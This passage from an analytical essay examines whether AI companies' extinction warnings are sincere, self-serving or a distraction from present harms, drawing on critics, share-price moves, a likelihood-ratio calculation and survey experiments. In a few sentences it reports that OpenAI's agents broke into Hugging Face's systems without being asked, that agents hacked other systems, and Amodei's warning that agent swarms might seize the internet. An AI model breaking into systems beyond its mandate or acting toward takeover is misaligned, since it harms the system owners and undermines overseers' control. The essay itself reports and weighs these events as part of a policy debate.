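Seymour reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), he had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game" on social media. Seymour's article in Jacobin is more careful. He doesn't doubt that Coxon, or Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, believes what he says. He argues that the fear itself serves as a justification for building the technology. People who think someone will build dangerous AI anyway can conclude that conscientious people should build it first, and that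 they will need enormous sums to do so. Fears of this kind helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. This argument explains how sincere fear can bring in investment, which the claim that the warnings are cynical publicity does not.

Seymour also argues that the fear is mistaken. A language model, he writes, has no more internal goals than a thermostat has. Researchers, he says, speak of its "goals" because this helps them predict its behaviour, and then they slip into treating those goals as real causes that could generate further ones, such as self-preservation. The answer is much the same as the one to Searle's objection about consciousness. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to, and the break-in was real even if Seymour would call it a regularity in their output.

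Emily Bender, who co-wrote the octopus and stochastic parrot papers, and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a more sweeping charge in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They group AI's boosters with its doomers because both believe that an immensely powerful machine is coming. Phillips describes them as perhaps the most vocal proponents of the criti-hype critique and summarises their view of AI as elaborate autocomplete that regularly makes things up. If that is right, a warning about superintelligence is free publicity for a product that doesn't exist. Their version of the charge fits Vinsel's definition best, but it depends on AI being weak, and it has become much less convincing as AI systems have found software flaws and proved theorems. Serazio's version works just as well if AI is strong.

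Serazio's own research casts doubt on how well warnings of doom sell AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the ones he describes, AI organises book clubs, writes children's fan letters and handles eulogies. Companies seem to prefer showing everyday uses to warning of catastrophe when they pay for airtime. Warnings that would put off television viewers may still appeal to investors, though.

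The science writer Philip Ball goes further than either of them, calling extinction by AI a story "imposed by the AI industry itself" in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The history doesn't support this, because AI researchers were already complaining about such warnings in 2009, when the people giving them had no industry backing. The companies have given the story a much larger audience, though.

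### Warnings as a way to shut out competitors

Regulatory capture happens when established companies shape rules to protect themselves, which they can do without bribery. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with sales of $20 billion would pay 0.1% of its revenue and hardly notice, but a start-up with sales of $20 million would owe all of its revenue and couldn't pay. The large company can therefore gain from the law, despite the expense, because it faces less competition.

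In October 2023, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open source. Ng had some grounds for suspicion, because in May of that year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested to a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models.

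Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Ng and Sacks have both invested in start-ups, so they had interests of their own.

The capture charge, unlike the advertising charge, implies that big companies should support safety laws. Their record is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, but that law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it poorly suited to crushing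 start-ups. This record doesn't clear the companies completely, since a firm can oppose a strict law and still hope for a lenient one that it helped to write.

A version of the charge that survives this evidence came from someone who wants more regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together like a "fanatically devoted collective". He proposed three steps:

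1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

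Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects that every proposal Amodei makes would benefit Anthropic. The company was leading the race, and it wanted the government to require its competitors to adopt tests and audits that it already used. Karpf also wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

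Karpf's most practical objection is that the evaluators would struggle to stay independent of Anthropic. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator doing similar work in Anthropic's office for a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. Matching Anthropic's pay would require money from funders who are deeply invested in the company. Karpf thinks the result would resemble the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in scandal. He also cites a critic who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, is understaffed and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

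Sacks and Karpf both think Anthropic wants rules that suit it, but they draw opposite conclusions. Sacks wanted fewer rules, while Karpf wants the government to write stricter ones and hold companies liable for harm. Either conclusion could be right even if the danger is real. According to a 2025 analysis in *AI & Society*, summarised by Longterm Wiki, safety rules are particularly open to regulatory capture. People who are terrified of AI have the most reason to worry about that.

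### Alexander's reply

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answered the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He thought this debate, unlike many about AI, was easy to settle, and gave three reasons why the warnings could not be a corporate scheme.

He argues first that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those with ties. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

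This is good evidence that the fear exists without the profit motive, though "just as worried" goes a little too far, because Alexander gives no figure for company staff to compare with the academics' answers. Hinton is an awkward example of an unaffiliated expert, since he had worked for Google for a decade. Bengio is a better one, because he had spent years in Montreal dismissing the idea and had no AI company to promote when he changed his mind. People who resign and give up money are also convincing about their own sincerity, but their opinions are not fully independent, because they came out of the same offices and social circles as the people who stayed.

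Phillips, who replied to Seymour from the left, likewise points to academics, regulators and whistleblowers who gain nothing from hype. One of his examples is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system. Bailey's warning is evidence of concern about AI outside the industry, but not necessarily of concern about extinction.

Alexander's second reason is that the company leaders feared AI before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a discussion of MIRI's strategy whose record runs to 62 pages. By 2017 he was working mainly on safety at OpenAI and worrying on a podcast about an arms race between companies. Alexander could have added that Elon Musk talked of "summoning the demon" a year before he helped to found OpenAI, and that Altman wrote in early 2015 about the threat from superhuman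 machines.

These dates refute the claim that the leaders made up the fear once they had something to sell. Seymour and Serazio never made that claim, so the dates don't count against their arguments. The dates are also consistent with a selection effect. If investors are drawn to founders who describe AI as powerful enough to end the world, sincere believers will tend to end up running the largest companies without anyone planning it.

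Alexander quotes a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that the company could avoid a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Brockman, at least, doesn't seem to have seen the fear of catastrophe as a sales technique. But Alexander also says that Brockman's business faction usually beat Amodei's safety faction, and such a company may well find commercial uses for its scientists' fears later.

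His third reason is that a plot like this would be "incredibly dumb". A company that calls its product deadly in the hope of a favourable licence may get a ban instead. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Current Affairs reached the same conclusion in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. But companies do adopt foolish strategies, and a plan that backfires in 2026 could have looked clever in 2023. This is the weakest of the three reasons because it assumes the companies foresaw how people would react.

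### What happened to share prices

Stock prices are one of the few measurements in this debate. Amodei's essay appeared over a weekend, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, closed down 3.3% on Monday 14 September, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Its competitor AMD fell 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk fell about 5%. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq index fell only 0.5%.

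*Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that shares in other technology companies, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, rose because investors had begun to separate companies that need AI spending to continue forever from those that could profit by cutting it. A slowdown would let Meta buy fewer chips, which would help Meta and hurt Nvidia. The next day, Nvidia's chief executive appeared at the same conference as Amodei and argued for the opposite policy, "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

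On that Monday the suppliers' shares fell and those of some of their largest customers rose, so it is misleading to talk about what "the industry" gains from warnings. The prices don't cover Anthropic, whose shares began trading only on 19 November, according to a caption in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026). They also reflect how investors reacted to a possible slowdown, not to a warning that AI is dangerous, and one day's trading is a small sample.

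There seems to be no good estimate of how much investment the extinction warnings have brought in, and one would be difficult to make. The warnings grew louder while the models were improving and sales were growing, so an investor who put money into Anthropic in 2025 had plenty of reasons to do so apart from the warnings.

### Two tobacco comparisons

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Scientists had been finding that smoking causes cancer. The executives decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly, and for decades they used the remaining doubt to hold off regulation.

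Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that AI companies could come to have a strong profit motive for playing down the danger of superintelligence. He thought they would find this easy, because the subject is uncertain and there were already plenty of honest sceptics to quote. He believed most scepticism at the time was sincere, but worried about how companies might later use it.

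In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) uses the same meeting to make the opposite accusation. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, and thinks AI executives promote a future danger to draw attention away from harms they are already causing. He notes that even the nuclear industry, which has had catastrophic accidents, always minimised its risks.

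He offers a chronology as evidence. American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 don't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules the companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

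The chronology shows that politicians picked up the language, but it can't show that the companies' warnings weakened the law. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and Hinton and Bengio had spoken out. There was also ordinary lobbying. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had asked European officials to soften the Act. Kayser-Bril blames the warnings for rules that were too weak, whereas Ng feared rules too strict for small developers. A company might want weak rules in one place and strict ones in another. But if critics count both outcomes as proof that the warnings served the companies, it is hard to imagine an outcome that would count against the charge.

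Baum and Kayser-Bril could each be right about different companies. Nvidia's chief executive wants to move as fast as possible. LeCun isn't worried, but Amodei is. All three have money at stake. Ball writes in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. If so, their reassurances are less reliable too.

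A cigarette company that admitted in 1953 that smoking kills would have been believed at once, because nobody buys cigarettes because they are deadly. But a warning about AI also serves as praise for its abilities, as it did with GPT-2, so the same kind of admission from an AI executive is much weaker evidence.

### How far self-interest discounts a warning

A short calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially sees a 10% chance that the danger is real. In 1,000 imaginary worlds that look like ours, the danger is then real in 100 and unreal in 900.

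Suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, and a company would warn about it in 80% of those. Because the company also has something to gain from warning, it would do so in 40% of the 900 worlds where the danger isn't real. That makes 80 warnings in dangerous worlds and 360 in safe ones. A warning therefore raises the probability of danger from 10% to 80 in 440, or about 18%, because the company is twice as likely to warn if the danger is real.

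An expert with nothing to gain might also warn in 80% of the dangerous worlds, but in only 8% of the safe ones. That gives 80 warnings against 72, and the probability rises to about 53%. In general,

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

| Who gives the warning | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
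|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with nothing to gain | 80% | 8% | 10 | 53% |
| A company with something to gain | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| A company that would warn whatever the facts | 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |
| A company that hides real dangers and advertises false ones | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 5% |

Self-interest makes companies more likely to issue a warning even if AI is safe, which pulls the likelihood ratio down towards 1. At 1, the warning is worthless as evidence, so the listener returns to his original 10% but has no reason to go lower. Critics who conclude that a warning is false because the companies profit from it treat worthless evidence for a claim as evidence against it.

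The last row of the table is the exception. If companies kept quiet about real dangers, as the tobacco companies did, a loud warning would be mildly reassuring. Some critics may be reasoning this way. But the tobacco companies' pattern fits the AI companies poorly, since OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed real incidents in which their agents hacked other systems.

More warnings add much evidence only if they are independent. If two companies reached their views separately, and each warning had a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would raise the probability to about 31%. Warnings from ten employees who spend time together and read the same essays are only slightly stronger evidence than a warning from one of them.

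### What Amodei's slowdown is worth as evidence

By this standard, the September essay deserves little weight by itself. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sincere leader would want everyone to slow down together, but so would a cynical one whose company was ahead. Karpf's complaint that the proposals match what Anthropic already does is weak evidence of cynicism for the same reason. A company that believed in outside evaluators would adopt them before recommending them, and so would a company seeking regulatory capture.

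By late November Anthropic had made a more tangible sacrifice by postponing the training of its next flagship model until January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial", and reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced models.

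This is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic acted alone and its competitors could use the six weeks to catch up. The evidence would be stronger if the delay were longer or had come before the share sale, when it might have put off buyers. Outsiders also can't easily tell how soon the model would otherwise have been ready. Caution may also benefit the company. Amodei writes that many people chose to work at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it makes other companies behave better. If he is right, a delay for safety hurts Anthropic less than it seems to.

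Amodei may have influenced policy as well. By November the White House had issued an "Accord on Super Intelligence" that, he said, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. That could mean that his warning led to a useful safeguard, or that the leading company's practices were becoming rules for everyone, as Karpf had feared. Amodei could have been sincere in either case.

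Even proof that he is sincere wouldn't show that he is right. That depends on his reasons, some of which can be checked. In September 2026 he wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. Security researchers can test how close AI systems are to doing that, regardless of who owns shares in Anthropic.

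## The dispute over whether extinction risk distracts from present harms

Even if Amodei is sincere, and right that AI could become catastrophic, many people in AI ethics would still object to how much attention his warnings get. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and its researchers fear that talk of extinction makes those harms easier to ignore. They and AI safety researchers distrust many of the same companies, but by 2023 the two groups often treated each other as opponents.

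### How the two camps formed

AI safety researchers took their central worry from philosophers and writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky and turned it into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating. AI ethics researchers drew more on law, sociology and critical theory, and studied systems already in use. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs that classified gender from photographs were less accurate for some groups than others.

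The two fields also explain failures differently, according to Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. If a program that ranks job applicants marks women down, a safety researcher would tend to say that its designers gave it the wrong objective, because they trained it to copy past hiring decisions when they wanted good employees. An ethics researcher could accept that explanation but would ask why the firm had favoured men, who decided to automate the choice and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

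Ethics researchers had several reasons for grouping safety advocates with AI's promoters. Some of their funding came from the same people. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, which made it the institute's largest listed donor. The two groups also shared employers, since many of the people who warned about AI worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both predicted that machines would soon be immensely powerful.

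In a December Wired article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) wrote that effective altruism was driving AI research and, ironically, creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and it has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety.

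These ties are real, but they don't show that everyone involved wanted the same thing. Musk funded both a company that wanted to build AGI and an institute that, in March 2023, asked such companies to stop.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify synthetic media. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, though the early list included forged signatures of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

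The letter opened by stating that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The first work cited in the supporting footnote was "Stochastic Parrots", which had argued that language models understand nothing.

Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied within days to the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", saying that it encourages people to trust what chatbots produce and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They blamed the letter's outlook on longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the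 most important considerations in ethics, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm.

They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, among which they listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

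The claim that the letter addressed none of the present harms was too strong. The letter asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, and said "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. But it did not mention data workers or artists, and its main demand concerned models nobody had built yet.

The complaint about hype has better support. To show that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, the letter cited a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, and OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4. People who distrusted the companies could fairly say that the institute was repeating the companies' claims about their own product. The claim about AI's abilities has held up well since, but outsiders had little means of checking it in March 2023. But the letter also asked the companies to stop work on their next product,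 which would be an unusual request in an advertisement.

The letter said that society had paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects", and a footnote made the dispute worse by giving eugenics as an example. Gebru and colleagues answered that eugenics had done real harm and continues today. Gebru was already working on a paper that made eugenics central to the case against AGI.

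### TESCREAL

Gebru wrote the paper with Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once been a longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which wants people to enhance themselves with technology;
- extropianism and cosmism, which want posthuman minds to spread through space;
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a superhuman intelligence;
- rationalism, here meaning the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning;
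- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other six movements are closely connected to it. The movements' members overlap, and many share the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ. They promise that AGI will bring utopia and warn that it may bring doom, which Gebru and Torres call "two sides of the same coin". Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have put in tens of billions of dollars. On this account, the result is a race to build AGI in which companies can call themselves safety organisations while making unsafe products.

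Crary (2026) recounts in *doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. When he introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he was thinking of threats to humanity's potential to develop into something posthuman.

Brennan grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the people grouped under the label have something in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Yet they agree that AI will largely determine the future, that human minds are not unique, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting.

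Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. *Against TESCREALISM* argues more bluntly that anyone can discredit an idea by inventing a set that contains it along with some bad ones.

Even Yoshua Bengio was given the label. In May 2023 Gebru wrote that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, on the grounds that he had written about "rogue AI" and cited people like Bostrom, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). Citing Bostrom on rogue AI is poor evidence that someone has adopted a philosophy of posthuman space settlement, and Bengio had spent years telling his students that they read too much science fiction.

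The moral theory also matters less to the dispute than the label suggests. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years doesn't need a theory about trillions of future people to object. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about how likely this is. Brennan also reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on policy.

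"The TESCREAL Bundle," by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, traces the history of the ideas behind artificial general intelligence, but that history can't settle whether AI is dangerous. The paper's most useful argument doesn't depend on the history, and a safety researcher could accept it in full. Gebru and Torres point out that engineers can't design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has defined what it is for.

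### The argument from distraction

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list present harms that include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their staff. They think companies' warnings misdirect regulators. For example, AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary commitments. Hanna and Bender call these commitments toothless and say they hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real risks.

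The bioethicist Nancy Jecker says in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most of the people leading the discussion don't need to worry that a sexist algorithm will refuse them a job or a loan, so they might not notice what the discussion leaves out.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, explain in Noema how the distraction is supposed to happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every risk, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up looking at the same thing. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

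1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Stories about extinction take up some of them.
3. What they take would otherwise have gone to AI's present harms, and not to some unrelated subject.
4. People therefore worry less about present harms, funders give less to those who work on them, or governments do less about them.

People have limited attention, but whether articles about extinction risk draw it away from present harms depends largely on what readers would otherwise have read. Someone who spends ten minutes on such an article may be giving up ten minutes of football news, and the article might even lead them to one about biased algorithms.

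Richards and colleagues also describe a conflict between reducing extinction risk and addressing present harms that would remain even if lawmakers had time for both. A law against publishing powerful models might help prevent a rogue AI, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

Calling extinction risk a distraction also assumes that the danger is remote. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend relatively little because it is so improbable. They note that AI depends on people for electricity and chips and could do without them only if the economy were fully automated, and that people would have many chances to intervene before then. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that a superintelligence could manipulate people and markets to get what it needed. If the risk is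 as low as Richards and colleagues think, a large effort to reduce it is wasteful, but if it is 10%, taking some attention away from other problems would be sensible, and calling that a distraction would assume the very point in dispute.

### Testing it on newspaper readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

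The researchers assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

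The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The last column is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
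| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised it. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

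One result does point towards distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this drop. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop remains possible, but one as large as May's looks unlikely.

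These experiments test only the claim in the last step that people worry less, and only immediately after participants had read the material. The questionnaire itself reminded everyone of bias and job losses, whereas in ordinary life someone who has read about extinction may never come across an article about bias, because an editor had room for only one of them. No participant had to decide what to print, fund or legislate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the results count against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

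People on the safety side sometimes claimed more. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* said the study showed that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

A later experiment casts doubt on how well extinction stories hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health increase concern about AI. They think campaigns centred on extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to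 find out which messages work.

### News, money and law

An editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that extinction risk came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in the months before Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

*Examining Popular Arguments* breaks arguments like the editorial's into parts. Talk of extinction supposedly brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. If all that happens, the argument goes, present harms get neglected.

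The paper finds little evidence that talk of extinction risk drove investment, gave executives their influence over policy, or drew attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about AI. Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew after extinction became a major topic. The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though it concedes there may be some trade-offs. One of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter.

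The search figures are weaker evidence than they look. Interest in everything to do with AI rose sharply after ChatGPT, so searches about bias could have grown even if talk of extinction drew some attention away from it. Nobody can observe how much those searches would have grown in 2023 without that talk.

AlgorithmWatch points out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is much more than the best-known ethics organisations receive, but it diverted money from them only if they would otherwise have received it, and Open Philanthropy's donors might have spent it on pandemics or malaria instead. The ethics organisations don't seem to have lost their own funders. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement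 on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

The legislative record is mixed. *Examining Popular Arguments* points to Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and to California, where the governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. These cases show that governments can deal with both present harms and catastrophic risk, but they don't rule out that one took time from the other, because legislators had spent months on SB 1047. At Britain's summit, three of the four discussions of risks were about subjects connected with existential risk, though the organisers said other bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

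Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, take the opposite view. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They think this kind of speculation is bad for regulation. Their review is good evidence about the papers, some of which define dangerous AI as AI that has become conscious. But their claim about the effect on lawmaking is based mainly on examples, including SB 1047, and on other critics' opinions.

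Some politicians have accepted the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

Little evidence supports the strong form of the argument, that every hour spent on extinction risk is an hour taken from the victims of AI. A weaker form, that the two concerns sometimes compete for the same people's time, is much harder to test but may well be true. For example, an official who spends a week preparing for a summit on rogue AI can't spend that week on wrongful arrests.

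### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. About 45% of those used only safety vocabulary, 46% used only ethics vocabulary, and under 10% used both. They then looked at who had written papers with whom.

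In one count of research collaborations, 83.1% were between people in the same field, either AI safety or AI ethics. The two groups are roughly equal in size, so random pairing would give about half. After five steps from co-author to co-author, a safety researcher could reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels had been assigned at random.

The division between the two fields is real, but Roytburg and Miller's method exaggerates it. They classified people by the papers they wrote, so when two people write a safety paper together, both are counted as closer to safety. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the fields are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels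 are assigned at random, so most of that fragility comes from how scientists collaborate in general. The study didn't cover citations, so the two groups may read each other more than they write together.

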